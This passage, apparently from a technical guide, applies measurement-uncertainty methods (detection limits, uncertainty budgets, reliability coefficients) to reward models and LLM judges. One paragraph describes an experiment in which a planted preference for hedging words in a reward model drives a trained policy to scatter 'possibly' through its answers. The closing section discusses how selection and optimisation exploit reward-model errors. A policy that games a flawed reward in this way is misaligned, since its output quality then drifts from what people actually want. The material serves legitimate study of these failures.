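People have to supply the baseline for changes to an answer's wording or style. The developer can show raters the original and altered versions and ask which they prefer. If they choose each half the time, the change is harmless on average, and any effect on the reward is the model's error. If they choose the altered version 60% of the time, a reward margin of 0.4 in its favour correctly reflects their preferences.

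One hundred comparisons are too few for such a check. A result near 50% would have a standard error of 5 percentage points, or 0.2 in the margin, which is too coarse to tell whether raters favor bold type by the 0.4 that a reward model gives it or have no preference. With 400 comparisons the standard error falls to 0.1, which is enough.

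## Resolution: the smallest difference in reward that means anything

A reward model might score one answer 2.3471 and another 2.3468. Best-of-n selection would return the first, however small the gap, and reinforcement learning would nudge the policy towards it. If the two answers are equally good, the extra 0.0003 does not reflect a difference in quality. A developer therefore needs to know how large a gap must be before it indicates that one answer is better.

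### Resolution and precision

The vocabulary that OIML reproduces defines resolution as the smallest change in the measured quantity that causes a perceptible change in the reading. The discrimination threshold is the largest change that causes no detectable change in the reading.

A kitchen scale that displays weight in steps of 5 g shows 500 g every time for a 501 g bag. Its repeatability is perfect, but adding 1 g of salt doesn't change the reading. A laboratory balance may have the opposite fault. Its last digits are noise if it displays ten-thousandths of a gram but its readings scatter by a hundredth.

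Rewards also come with more digits than are meaningful, and some of those digits only reflect the number format. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, the available values between 2 and 4 are 1/64 apart, so the closest available values to a reward of 2.34375 are 2.328125 and 2.359375. A finer format would not make the reward a more accurate measure of quality.

Tiny margins would be nearly impossible to check even if they were real. A margin of 0.001 predicts that raters will prefer the higher-scoring answer 50.025% of the time. A developer would need about 16 million comparisons to distinguish that from an even split by two standard errors.

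### Blanks and detection limits

Chemists find the smallest amount they can detect by first measuring blanks, which contain none of the substance. *Standard Operating Procedure to Optimize Resazurin-Based Viability Assays*, a guide to a test for living cells, gives the usual formula for the highest reading a blank is likely to produce:

limit of blank = mean of the blanks + 1.645 × standard deviation of the blanks

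If the readings follow a normal distribution, a blank exceeds this limit 5% of the time. The detection limit also guards against missing a substance that is present. It is another 1.645 standard deviations higher, so a laboratory would miss that amount of the substance only 5% of the time.

For a reward model that compares answers, a blank is a pair of equally good answers. If the model is scalar, the two answers need to be different texts, because it normally gives identical texts the same score whatever its faults. The margin between the answers can err in either direction, so the first factor should be 1.96 instead of 1.645.

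In an invented example, the margins between equally good answers average 0 and have a standard deviation of 0.3, so the limit of blank is 0.59. If the margins between unequal answers have the same standard deviation, the detection limit is 1.08. If one expert grade corresponds to 0.6 of reward, this detection limit equals 1.8 grades. The margin between two answers one grade apart would exceed the limit of blank only about half the time.

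Real margins may not follow a normal distribution. *Development of an assay of plasma neurofilament light chain utilizing immunomagnetic reduction* avoids assuming one by ranking 60 blank readings and taking the value halfway between the 57th and 58th. A developer could do the same with the absolute margins of 60 equal pairs.

### Unequal scores for equal answers

*Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls a reward model oversensitive if it gives different scores to equally good answers. Benchmarks rarely reveal this because most of their questions have one answer labelled as best. The top models agree with the labels on 94% of RewardBench and 84% of RewardBench 2. Only the Ties part of RewardBench 2 has questions with several equally good answers, and it contributes a sixteenth of the average score.

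The researchers propose two measures. Write r for the reward, u for the true grade of quality, and ε for a tolerance below which a margin counts as a tie:

discriminative ability = P(r(A) > r(B) + ε, given that u(A) > u(B))

specificity = P(|r(A) − r(B)| ≤ ε, given that u(A) = u(B))

A larger tolerance raises specificity but lowers discriminative ability. Ordinary accuracy is a weighted sum of specificity and discriminative ability at zero tolerance. On a benchmark without ties, it measures only discriminative ability.

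Their example is the request "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019", which has several correct answers because the doubles champions count too. These are the scores that two public reward models gave to five correct answers and two wrong ones:

| Answer | Correct? | Skywork V1 | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novak Djokovic | Yes | −1.3 | 0.084 |
| Barbora Strýcová | Yes | −1.7 | 0.048 |
| Hsieh Su-wei | Yes | −8.2 | 0.042 |
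| Juan Sebastián Cabal | Yes | −15.4 | 0.031 |
| Robert Farah | Yes | −19.3 | 0.032 |
| Jack Sock | No | −18.8 | 0.035 |
| Martina Hingis | No | −21.9 | 0.031 |

Cabal and Farah won the men's doubles together, yet Skywork scored them 3.9 points apart. It scored Djokovic 18 points above Farah, which under the Bradley-Terry formula means a rater would choose Farah over Djokovic about once in 66 million comparisons. With a tolerance of 3, Skywork's discriminative ability on this question was 83%, but its specificity was at most 25%. The corresponding figures for ArmoRM, whose scale is much narrower, were 58% and 19% with a tolerance of 0.008.

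### Why a perfect ranking can be oversensitive

A reward model can rank every better answer above every worse one and still be oversensitive. The proof assumes that each grade of quality adds an amount s to the reward, and that each answer also has an error η of less than s/2 in either direction:

r = s × u + d + η

Here d is a constant for the prompt. If two answers differ by at least one grade, quality separates their rewards by at least s. Their errors differ by less than s, so the errors can never reverse the order. If the answers have the same grade, s × u and d cancel, and the margin is the difference between the errors, which is almost never zero. At zero tolerance, discriminative ability is therefore 100% and specificity is 0%.

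No tolerance makes both measures perfect. If the errors are spread evenly over their range and ε is in units of s, then for neighbouring grades discriminative ability is 1 − ε²/2 and specificity is ε(2 − ε):

| Tolerance | Discriminative ability | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 99.5% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 87.5% | 75% |
| 0.67 | 78% | 89% |

The average of the two measures is highest, at 83%, when the tolerance is two-thirds of a grade. If there are only two grades, a developer can raise both measures to 100% by replacing rewards below the midpoint between the grades with 0 and rewards above it with 1.

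That result depends on the strict limit on errors. If the errors instead follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of half a grade, the paper's formulas give the midpoint cut a discriminative ability of 71% and a specificity of 73%, while the raw rewards at zero tolerance have a discriminative ability of 92%. The cut removes many false differences but also some real ones. Viswanathan and colleagues prove that the average of the two measures is still higher with the cut than with raw rewards at any tolerance below one grade, though the advantage can be very small.

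### Grouping rewards by their uncertainty

In practice, nobody knows where the cuts belong, so the researchers estimate them with dropout, which randomly switches off some of a network's units, here 2%. They score each answer four times with dropout and calculate the standard deviation of its scores. From these they estimate the probability that two answers' rewards lie within a chosen width of each other. They then group the answers so that this probability exceeds a chosen threshold for every pair in a group, and use the group's rank as the new reward for each answer in it.

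For the Skywork models, two answers could share a group if their rewards had at least an 80% probability of lying within 10 of each other. Suppose two answers score −2 and −8, each with a standard deviation of 3. The difference is 6, with a standard deviation of 4.2, so the probability is 83% and the answers can share a group. If the second answer scored −9, the probability would be 76% and they could not.

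The researchers chose these settings using 13 handwritten prompts. A width of 10 is surprisingly large, since a Bradley-Terry margin of 10 means odds of 22,000 to 1. The raw margins are probably much too large to read as log odds.

Dropout shows how much a score depends on particular units of the network, but not whether the score reflects quality, so a model that consistently favoured famous players would show little spread across dropout samples. Taking up to 12 samples instead of four made almost no difference to the results.

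On the Ties questions, with a tolerance of 10% of the spread of each prompt's rewards, grouping had these effects:

| Reward model | Discriminative ability | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2% → 97.4% | 42.4% → 52.5% |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1% → 96.0% | 45.2% → 50.4% |
| GRM | 97.0% → 82.6% | 41.4% → 78.5% |
| ArmoRM | 93.3% → 85.4% | 35.4% → 56.0% |

The benchmark's own accuracy measure is stricter because it requires every correct answer to a question to outscore every wrong one. A model fails the question if even one wrong answer falls in the same group as a correct answer. By this measure, Skywork V1's accuracy fell from 99% to 75% and GRM's from 83% to 35%.

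### Training on grouped rewards

The researchers trained policies with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that writes several answers to each prompt and favours those that score above the group's average. If all the answers are equally good, raw rewards still push the policy towards some of them. Grouped rewards give no push if all the answers fall into one group. (How much variation in reward training needs is a matter of fitness for purpose.)

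In one experiment, they planted a false preference by training a reward model on pairs of which 80% rewarded following instructions and 20% rewarded hedging words such as "possibly". A policy trained on its raw rewards improved at first, then got worse at following instructions as it hedged more. By the end, it scattered "possibly" through its answer to a riddle. A policy trained on the grouped rewards hedged less and kept its performance. When only 10% of the pairs rewarded hedging, raw rewards still did some harm.

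They then trained Llama 3.1 8B with each of the four public reward models, at two strengths of the penalty for drifting from the original model, and evaluated it on three benchmarks. Grouping improved the result by more than one standard deviation in 10 of the 24 comparisons and made no clear difference in the other 14.

With three runs per setting, differences of one standard deviation will often arise by chance, but chance should also have produced some losses. But a failed run can inflate the standard deviation enough to hide a loss. In one run with grouped Skywork V2 rewards, the policy failed on a mathematics benchmark by answering the worked examples in the prompt instead of the question. The results are encouraging, but they come from one small model and one training algorithm.

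### Does quality come in grades?

The theory assumes that the answers to a prompt fall into a finite number of grades, and that answers within a grade are exactly equal. Viswanathan and colleagues argue that this is realistic because people can perceive only a limited number of differences. The assumption is plausible when a prompt asks for the name of a champion, since an answer is either right or wrong.

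It is less plausible for essays. Suppose readers notice a difference in quality only if it is at least 0.5, and three essays have qualities of 1.0, 1.4 and 1.8. Readers cannot tell the first from the second, or the second from the third, but they can tell the first from the third. Any grading must either give different grades to two essays that seem equal or give the first and third the same grade. The psychologist R. Duncan Luce made this point in 1956 about cups of coffee with slightly different amounts of sugar.

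The two measures can still be used despite this objection if a developer defines specificity over pairs whose quality differs by less than a stated amount, instead of pairs that are exactly equal. But no cut would then be perfect, because some nearly equal answers would always fall on opposite sides of it.

It is also hard to establish that two answers are equally good. The researchers treated all the correct answers to a Ties question as equally good, and all the wrong ones as equally bad. But someone who asks for a Wimbledon winner may well expect a singles champion, which would make Djokovic a better answer than Farah. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) excluded 51 pairs of correct answers from the Ties questions because nobody had independently checked that they were equally good.

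### Showing a judge the same answer twice

Two copies of the same answer are certain to be equal, so they make a useful blank for a judge that reads both answers together. Usami and colleagues borrow the term "dark current", the small current that a light sensor produces in complete darkness, for a judge's preference between identical answers when a tie was allowed. This preference differs from noise between repeated calls, since a judge could make the same false choice every time.

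The study used 102 questions from RewardBench 2. For each one, the judge compared two copies of the answer the benchmark labels better, and separately compared that answer with a worse one of similar length. A neutral prompt asked which response was better and allowed a tie if they were about equal. A strict prompt told the judge to choose only if one response had "a material quality advantage". A judge passed if, with 95% confidence, it preferred one of two identical copies less than 5% of the time and chose the better answer at least 75% of the time.

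| Judge | Prompt | Invented preferences | Chose the better answer (lower bound) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | Neutral | 0 of 102 | 82% (78%) |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Strict | 0 of 102 | 59% (54%) |
| Qwen3.6 35B | Neutral | 0 of 102 | 87% (83%) |
| Qwen3.6 35B | Strict | 0 of 102 | 79% (74.5%) |
| gpt-oss-120b | Neutral | 2 of 102 | 89% (85%) |
| gpt-oss-120b | Strict | 0 of 102 | 87% (82%) |

The true rate of invented preferences may be above zero even if none appear in 102 independent trials. If the rate is p, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)¹⁰². That chance falls to 5% when p is 0.029, so the 95% upper bound on the rate is 2.9%.

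With the strict prompt, both Qwen judges passed the blank test but failed the test of choosing the better answer, Qwen3.6 by only half a percentage point. With the neutral prompt, gpt-oss-120b failed the blank test but passed the other. Its two invented preferences gave an upper bound of 6%, so its true rate may be below 5%, but the evidence could not rule out a higher one.

The two tests need separate evidence because a judge that always answered "tie" would never invent a preference. The strict prompt moved Qwen2.5 in that direction. Over 204 comparisons of unequal answers, its wrong choices fell from 35 to 16, but its ties rose from 1 to 67. Whether that is an improvement depends on how harmful a wrong choice is compared with a tie.

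A judge that passes the test with identical answers may still prefer one of two answers that differ only in wording. In a smaller exploratory study, three judges called a tie on all 40 ordinary identical pairs. But when two differently worded answers met the same requirements, the judges preferred one of them in 100%, 99% and 26% of calls. The first judge, Llama 3.1 8B, was mostly responding to position, since it chose the same slot in both orders for 58 of 60 pairs. A strict prompt cut the third judge's false preferences from 26% to zero, but the rate at which it correctly chose an answer that met one more requirement also fell, from 94% to 50%.

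Programs allow a better test of answers that are different but equally good. Usami and colleagues wrote 96 simple tasks, each with a correct program, an equivalent program written differently and a faulty version, and checked the programs on every input in a limited range. Three judges, including gpt-oss-120b, called every equivalent pair a tie in both orders and with both prompts. All three also passed the test of choosing the correct program over the faulty one. The tasks came from only eight templates, so the results are weak evidence about harder code and no evidence about essays.

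A judge can also pass both tests overall and still do badly on one kind of task. On another 485 RewardBench 2 questions, a Qwen3.5 judge invented no preferences and chose the better answer in about 80% of comparisons with the strict prompt. But on questions that tested whether an answer followed precise instructions, it chose the better answer in only 58 of 154 comparisons (38%).

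## The uncertainty budget of a reward

A retraining experiment, a ruggedness test and a length correction each give a figure for one kind of error. To decide whether one answer is really better than another, a developer needs to know the combined size of these errors. Laboratories calculate this with an uncertainty budget, a table that lists the size of each source of uncertainty and combines them into one figure for the result, using the rules in the GUM.

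### How the calculation works

Listing the sources of uncertainty is the hard part. UKAS's *The expression of uncertainty and confidence in measurement* (2024), a guide from Britain's accreditation body for laboratories, starts with the example of someone reading a room thermometer. The person first has to define the measurand, which might be the temperature at one spot or the average for the room. They then have to consider whether the thermometer is accurate, whether it has drifted since its last calibration, how finely they can read it, and whether their hand is warming it.

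The arithmetic is easier. In the form that Piano (2026), in *An Introduction to Measurement Uncertainty*, explains, it comes down to these steps:

1. Write the measurement model, an equation that gives the result in terms of its inputs, and correct the result for known systematic errors.
2. Give each input a standard uncertainty.
3. Multiply it by the input's sensitivity coefficient, which is how much the result changes when the input changes by one unit.
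4. Square these products, add them up and take the square root, which gives the combined standard uncertainty.
5. If the errors in two inputs tend to move together, add a covariance term for that pair before taking the square root.
6. Multiply by a coverage factor k, usually 2, to get the expanded uncertainty. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the result plus or minus this amount covers the true value about 95% of the time.

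Write c for a sensitivity coefficient, u for a standard uncertainty and r for the correlation between two inputs' errors. With two inputs, the combined standard uncertainty is

√(c₁²u₁² + c₂²u₂² + 2c₁c₂r₁₂u₁u₂)

More inputs add more terms of the same two kinds. Independent errors partly cancel, so uncertainties of 0.3 and 0.4 combine to 0.5 instead of 0.7. Because the uncertainties are squared, the largest lines dominate the total, and a line a tenth the size of the largest hardly affects it.

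The GUM distinguishes two ways of finding a standard uncertainty. A Type A evaluation applies statistics to repeated observations. Five readings from UKAS's thermometer have a standard deviation of 0.29 °C, so their mean has a standard uncertainty of 0.29/√5, or 0.13 °C. A Type B evaluation relies on other knowledge, such as a calibration certificate, earlier data or expert judgement. The thermometer's display rounds to the nearest 0.1 °C, so the rounding error is at most 0.05 °C in either direction. If every value in that range is equally likely, the standard uncertainty is 0.05/√3, or 0.03 °C.

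Type A and Type B describe how someone obtained an uncertainty figure, and either type can apply to a random or a systematic error. A Type B figure based on long experience may be more reliable than a Type A standard deviation from ten observations, which is itself uncertain by about 24%.

### A budget for one margin

Suppose, with invented numbers throughout, that a reward model scores an 800-word medical answer 1.40 above a 100-word reference answer. The developer has found that the model adds 0.20 for every doubling of length, whatever the quality. The answer is three doublings longer than the reference, so the corrected margin is 1.40 − 3 × 0.20 = 0.80. The measurement model is

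M = m − b × L + e₁ + e₂ + e₃ + e₄ + e₅

Here m is the raw margin, b is the length slope and L is the number of doublings. The e terms are the errors from repeated calls, the prompt template, retraining, the choice of annotators and the definition of the measurand. The developer's best estimate of each e is zero, but each has an uncertainty:

| Source | Evidence | Type | Standard uncertainty | Share of variance |
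|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated calls | Spread of 30 repeated margins | A | 0.10 | 4% |
| Prompt template | Spread over ten permitted templates | A | 0.20 | 15% |
| Retraining | Spread over five random seeds, same annotators | A | 0.30 | 34% |
| Choice of annotators | Experience with an earlier reward model | B | 0.25 | 24% |
| Length correction | Standard error of the slope | A | 0.15 | 8% |
| Definition of the measurand | Judgement | B | 0.20 | 15% |

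Only the length line has a sensitivity coefficient other than 1. An error in the slope changes the margin by three times as much, so the slope's standard uncertainty of 0.05 contributes 0.15 to the uncertainty of the margin.

The definition line is there because the developer wants to know which answer licensed physicians would prefer but hasn't specified which country's treatment guidelines those physicians follow. The developer judges that the choice of guidelines could move the margin by up to 0.35 in either direction, which gives a standard uncertainty of 0.35/√3, or 0.20.

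If the errors are independent, the combined standard uncertainty is

√(0.10² + 0.20² + 0.30² + 0.25² + 0.15² + 0.20²) = √0.265 = 0.515

With k = 2, the expanded uncertainty is 1.03, so the margin is 0.80 ± 1.03, or −0.23 to 1.83. Because this interval includes zero, the developer has not established at about the 95% level that the answer is better than the reference. Assuming a normal distribution, the margin has about a 94% chance of being positive. The size of the preference is much less certain, since the interval corresponds to between 44% and 86% of physicians preferring the answer.

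Those percentages come from converting the two ends of the interval. Calculating the uncertainty of the preference probability with a sensitivity coefficient would give 47% to 91% instead, because that method treats the logistic curve as a straight line. When a measurement model is strongly curved, metrologists often use the Monte Carlo method, which simulates the model many times with randomly drawn inputs.

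The developer must also avoid counting an error twice. The retraining experiment kept the same annotators, so the table needs a separate line for their effect. If each retrained model had been trained on labels from a new group of annotators, the spread between models would already include that effect.

### What to average

A budget shows where further measurement would help. The table below changes only the lines named and leaves the others as they were:

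| What the developer averages over | Combined | Expanded (k = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.515 | 1.03 |
| Unlimited calls to one model | 0.505 | 1.01 |
| Four retrained models | 0.444 | 0.89 |
| Four retrained models, each with new annotators | 0.388 | 0.78 |
| Unlimited calls, templates and retrainings | 0.354 | 0.71 |

Calling the same model thousands of times barely reduces the uncertainty. Using four retrained models reduces it more, to 0.436 rather than the 0.444 in the table, because scoring with four models also averages four calls. Recruiting new annotators for each model brings the expanded uncertainty just below 0.80. If the average margin stayed at 0.80, the developer could then conclude that the answer is better than the reference, though the average would probably change with more models.

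Averaging over calls, templates and retrainings cannot reduce the uncertainty below 0.354. The remaining uncertainty comes from the annotators, the length slope and the definition. The definition's contribution is probably the easiest to reduce, since the developer only has to decide which guidelines the physicians should follow.

### Fifty thousand calls to three judges

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) measured the components of such a budget for judges. Four chatbots answered 36 requests about hazards such as self-harm and violent crime. Dropping three refusals left 141 items, each a request with its response. Three judges classified every item as safe or unsafe, using five wordings of the instructions and three temperature settings, with eight repetitions of each combination. This took 50,760 calls and cost about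 $12.

The interaction between judge and item was the largest component, at 43.9% of the variance. The judges mostly agreed on what share of responses was safe but disagreed about which ones. The wording of the instructions accounted for only about 4%. Messing treats that as a lower bound because the variants were a language model's rephrasings of one instruction, and instructions written by different people would probably differ more.

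These percentages depend on the scale and the judges, so other developers can't copy them as constants, though the ranking of the components is more reliable. The scale matters a lot here because the judges called 94% of the items safe. On a log-odds scale, the share from the interaction between judge and item rose to 87%. In a separate check of different judges, that share was 60.6% for three frontier models from different companies and 28.3% for three open-weight models.

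Evaluators usually calculate a standard error from the spread between items under a single configuration, which leaves out variation from the choice of judge and wording. On the safety task, this standard error was 43% too small. The resulting 95% intervals covered the true value only 80% of the time, compared with 93% for intervals based on all the components. For ratings of political ideology on a five-point scale, coverage was 49% with the usual standard error and 93% with the full one.

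On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the usual standard error was 57% too small. Coverage was still 93%, because wording hardly affected two of the three models tested. Even so, such narrow intervals would make small differences between models look more certain than they were.

Messing's method comes from generalizability theory, which educational researchers developed to study how far a test score depends on the particular questions and examiners. It first estimates the variance components, then predicts the precision of designs that nobody has run. Leaving out several interactions, the variance of an average over N items, V wordings, M judges and R repetitions is

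σ²(item)/N + σ²(wording)/V + σ²(item × judge)/(N × M) + σ²(noise)/(N × V × M × R)

Extra repetitions reduce only the last term. On the safety task, going from one judge and one wording to three of each would cut the standard error by 49% but require nine times as many calls. Keeping three judges and using all five wordings and eight repetitions would require 120 times as many calls as the simplest design and reduce the standard error by only another 3%.

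The formula also shows why a budget for one margin doesn't apply to an average. For a single answer, N is 1, so disagreement about that answer counts in full. Suppose a developer compares two policies on 100 prompts. If the 0.30 for retraining is an independent error on each prompt, it shrinks to 0.03 in the average. But if a change of template moves every margin by the same 0.20, the average also moves by 0.20, however many prompts there are.

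Averaging can't remove a bias that the judges share, but Messing found that it improved accuracy somewhat on 50 chatbot responses about state institutions. Nine people had labelled which country each response favoured. Single configurations matched the human majority 76.3% of the time on average, ranging from 66% to 84%. Averaging over judges and temperatures matched it 80% of the time and outperformed 73% of the single configurations. This is a modest result from only 50 responses, and a lucky choice of configuration would have done better.

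### Uncertainty that a model reports about itself

Building a budget takes several experiments, so estimating uncertainty from the reward model itself looks easier. In an ensemble, several models score the same answer, and the developer uses the spread of their scores as the uncertainty. Dropout, which Viswanathan and colleagues used to group rewards, produces a spread from a single network. A Bayesian layer replaces some of the network's fixed weights with probability distributions, so the output is also a distribution.

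*RewardUQ* (2026) brings several of these methods into one framework, in which a reward model gives each reward a single value and an upper and lower bound. The bounds should also be calibrated, so that they contain the true preference probabilities as often as stated.

Such bounds describe epistemic uncertainty, which comes from limited knowledge. Variation in the thing being measured causes a different kind, called aleatoric uncertainty. If 69% of physicians prefer an answer, the disagreement among them is aleatoric, and more data won't remove it. Not knowing whether the figure is 69% or 50% is epistemic. An ordinary reward model that predicts 69% gives no estimate of this epistemic uncertainty.

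In *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Context of Metrology* (2024), Adel, Bilson and colleagues at the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's metrology institute, explain why the second kind matters more for machine learning than for most instruments. Conventional GUM calculations assume that the metrologist knows the measurement model, often from physics. A neural network learns its model from data, so the model is uncertain even when its inputs are exact. They add that if a model is untrustworthy, so is its uncertainty evaluation. For example, if a network is too simple to capture a pattern in the data, its stated uncertainty will not account for that failure.

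With an ensemble of reward models, the developer should calculate the spread of the margins, the differences between two answers' scores, rather than the spread of the scores themselves, because the zero of the reward scale is arbitrary. Suppose three models score one answer 3.0, 5.0 and 1.0, and another answer to the same prompt 2.2, 4.3 and 0.1. The scores for each answer have a standard deviation of about 2, but the margins are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9, with a standard deviation of only 0.1.

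An ensemble works well for filling in the retraining line, but even a good ensemble covers only part of the budget. In the worked example, models that differ only in their random seed would have margins with a standard deviation of about 0.316, which combines the lines for retraining and repeated calls. An interval of two standard deviations either side would run from 0.17 to 1.43, and the developer would wrongly conclude that the sign of the margin was established. The ensemble misses the 62% of the variance that comes from the template, annotators, length correction and definition, because its models share all four.

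The way developers train an ensemble can also change what its spread means. *Soft Specialists* (2026) trains several language models together on preference data, so that different models can account for conflicting preferences. It reports that, on prompts where a model must decide whether to refuse, their disagreement reflects conflicting safety pressures. This disagreement may help developers find hard cases, but the spread depends partly on how far the training encourages the models to specialise. A developer would have to check the spread against people's choices before entering it in a budget as a standard uncertainty.

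### What reliability coefficients leave out

A Bayesian analysis of judges shows how small a reported uncertainty can be while the scores remain unstable. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, examined seven judges. Item response theory is the branch of statistics that separates the ability of a student from the difficulty of the questions. The researchers used it to separate the quality of an answer from the habits of the judge. In their model, the probability that a judge gives an answer a rating of at least k is

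P(rating ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(θ − βₖ)))

Here θ is the answer's quality, α is how sharply the judge responds to quality, and βₖ is the quality at which a rating of k or higher becomes more likely than not. Each judge used four versions of its instructions: the original, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks and one with synonyms. Each version had its own α and β, while θ stayed the same.

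The analysis gives two figures, marginal reliability and prompt consistency. Marginal reliability is the share of variation in the quality estimates that is not due to the model's uncertainty about them, and the researchers accept 0.7 or more. For prompt consistency, they calculate how much answers with the same rating differ in estimated quality. They accept up to 10% variation in that amount between the four versions.

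When Gemini 2.5 Flash judged generated and edited images, its reliability was between 0.92 and 0.94 on all six measures, which implies that uncertainty accounted for at most 8% of the variation. But its prompt consistency figure was between 100% and 132%, more than ten times the limit. A developer who looked only at reliability would have missed the effect of trivial edits to the prompt. Four versions are too few to measure this effect precisely, and stronger judges have since appeared, but the gap is too large to dismiss. None of the seven judges met both standards on every criterion.

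Low reliability is also hard to interpret. Choi and colleagues take a value below 0.7 as a sign that a model lacks the basic ability to judge. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, objects that the value also depends on which answers the judge scored. Reliability is roughly the variance in true quality divided by the sum of that variance and the error variance. In the worked budget, the error variance is 0.265. If the true margins in a set of answers have a standard deviation of 1.0, the reliability is 1/1.265, or 0.79. If the answers are more alike and the standard deviation is 0.5, the same instrument has a reliability of 0.25/0.515, or 0.49, which is below the 0.7 threshold.

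Zhu demonstrated the problem with a set of short science answers built so that the correct verdict on every point was known. Claude Haiku 4.5, acting as the judge, checked 180 of them against ten-point checklists and got 4.7% of the verdicts wrong. Zhu then calculated KR-20, a coefficient from classical test theory that describes how consistently the points on a test rank the people who take it. KR-20 was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones. The values were this close partly by chance, because random errors at the same rate would have lowered the coefficient to about 0.47. But anyone who read 0.52 as the judge's reliability would have rated a perfect scorer about the same. In simulations with the judge's error rate held fixed, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how much the answers differed.

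The dependability index, a statistic from generalizability theory, had a similar weakness. With a pass mark of six points out of ten, the judge made the correct pass-or-fail decision for 90% of answers, but the index was 0.52 for the judge's verdicts and 0.54 for the correct verdicts.

The common cause is that using one judge with one set of instructions can't show how results vary between judges or instructions. Zhu recommends varying the wording, calculating every coefficient for the correct verdicts as well, and reporting the judge's two kinds of error separately. This judge accepted 10.4% of points that were missing from an answer but rejected only 0.1% of those that were present. Those rates show which way the judge errs, which no reliability coefficient does. A standard uncertainty in units of margin has a similar advantage over a ratio because it doesn't automatically change when the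 answers become more alike.

### Can a developer trust the total?

A budget contains only the sources of uncertainty that someone thought of, so it omits any systematic error that nobody has recognised, however carefully the developer follows the procedure. The worked example has no line for the choice of base model, though Christian and colleagues found that this choice affects rewards. OIML's *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2020), the part of the GUM on measurement models, requires metrologists to consider the uncertainty that comes from choosing one model over another.

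The developer can test the total even when the list of components is incomplete, by having physicians compare a sample of answers with their reference answers and counting how often the intervals contain the margin that the physicians' choices imply. Suppose intervals of ±1.03 do so for only 80% of the pairs instead of 95%. If the errors are normal and centred on zero, their standard deviation is about 0.80, and the missing component is √(0.80² − 0.515²), or about 0.62, which is twice the largest component in the table. Part of the 0.62 will be sampling error in the physicians' figures, which the developer has to subtract before looking for a new source. The test also covers only answers like those in the sample, and training a policy may expose errors that ordinary answers don't reveal.

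Correlation between errors can raise or lower the combined uncertainty. In the worked example, the annotators may all have trained in one country, so an error in the choice of annotators would tend to go with an error in the definition. A correlation of 0.5 between those two lines would add 2 × 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.05 to the variance and raise the combined uncertainty from 0.515 to 0.561. Annotators who like long answers, however, may raise both the raw margin and the length slope that the developer subtracts. If those errors have a correlation of 0.5, the combined uncertainty falls from 0.515 to 0.477. The combined uncertainty cannot exceed the sum of the lines, 1.20, which it would reach only if all the errors were perfectly correlated and pushed the margin in the same direction.

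Estimating every correlation separately would take a lot of data. It is often easier to vary the related sources together and enter their combined uncertainty as one line in the budget. For example, the developer could repeatedly recruit new annotators, retrain the model and estimate a new length slope. The spread in rewards across these rebuilds would include the effects of the correlations.

Ignoring correlation would do the most damage in best-of-n selection. Suppose two candidates have margins of 0.80 and 0.50 over the same reference, each with a standard uncertainty of 0.515. If their errors were independent, the difference of 0.30 would have a standard uncertainty of 0.73. But the same model scored both candidates against the same reference, so the margins share many errors, which cancel in the difference. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, the standard uncertainty is 0.23. The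 developer therefore needs a separate budget for the difference between candidates.

The most serious objection is that adding variances assumes a difference of 0.3 means the same everywhere on the scale, which isn't true of an ordinal scale. The assumption is reasonable for small margins, where the sign is in doubt, if the reward model passes the test on triples of responses. It is harder to justify for ratings from 1 to 5. The model that Choi and colleagues used estimates each threshold from the data, so it doesn't treat the steps between ratings as equal. If the thresholds for ratings of 2, 3, 4 and 5 were −2, −1, 1.5 and 2, a rating of 3 would cover a range of quality five times as wide as a rating of 4. The developer could then build the budget in units of θ. This still assumes a single scale of quality and a logistic curve, so it needs testing as much as the Bradley-Terry model does.

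A developer who needs only the order of two answers doesn't have to add scores. They can repeat the whole procedure with randomly chosen templates, retrained models and batches of annotators, and count how often the answer beats the reference. If it wins 184 of 200 runs, the order holds in 92% of them, regardless of the scale of the scores. The count doesn't reflect uncertainty from anything that stayed fixed, such as the definition, and 200 runs that reuse the same five retrained models provide much less evidence than 200 independent ones. The count is also not enough for reinforcement learning, which needs the distances between scores as well as their order.

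## Validated range: what optimisation does to the measurement

The tests described so far treat responses as fixed, like laboratory samples. The comparison with laboratory measurement is weakest here, because training changes a policy to raise the score the reward model gives it. A reward model could pass every test on ordinary answers and still incorrectly score the answers a policy produces after training.

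A statistic becomes less reliable when people start basing decisions on it. Economists call this Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who described it in 1975. With reward models, it happens in two ways. Selection favours answers that the reward model mistakenly scores too high, even if the policy never changes. Extrapolation begins when training moves the policy towards outputs unlike those on which the developer tested the reward model.

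### Choosing the highest score also chooses errors

Suppose a policy writes 16 answers to a prompt. Their true quality has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model adds an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The scores then have a standard deviation of √(1² + 0.5²), or 1.118. The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest score averages 1.97.

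Quality accounts for 80% (1/1.25) of the variance in the scores. Gao, Schulman and Hilton prove in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) that, with errors of this kind, an answer's expected quality is the same fraction of its score. The highest-scoring answer has an average score of 1.97, so its quality averages 0.8 × 1.97 = 1.58 and the other 0.39 is error. This bias appears only in the answer that the system returns. A trueness test on all 16 answers would not find it, because their errors average zero.

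The selection is still worthwhile. A perfect reward model would have picked answers with an average quality of 1.77, so the imperfect one achieves 89% of the possible gain. With 1,000 answers instead of 16, the score overstates the winner's quality by more, averaging 3.62 against a quality of 2.90, but quality still rises. A developer who knows both variances can correct the winner's score by multiplying it by 0.8.

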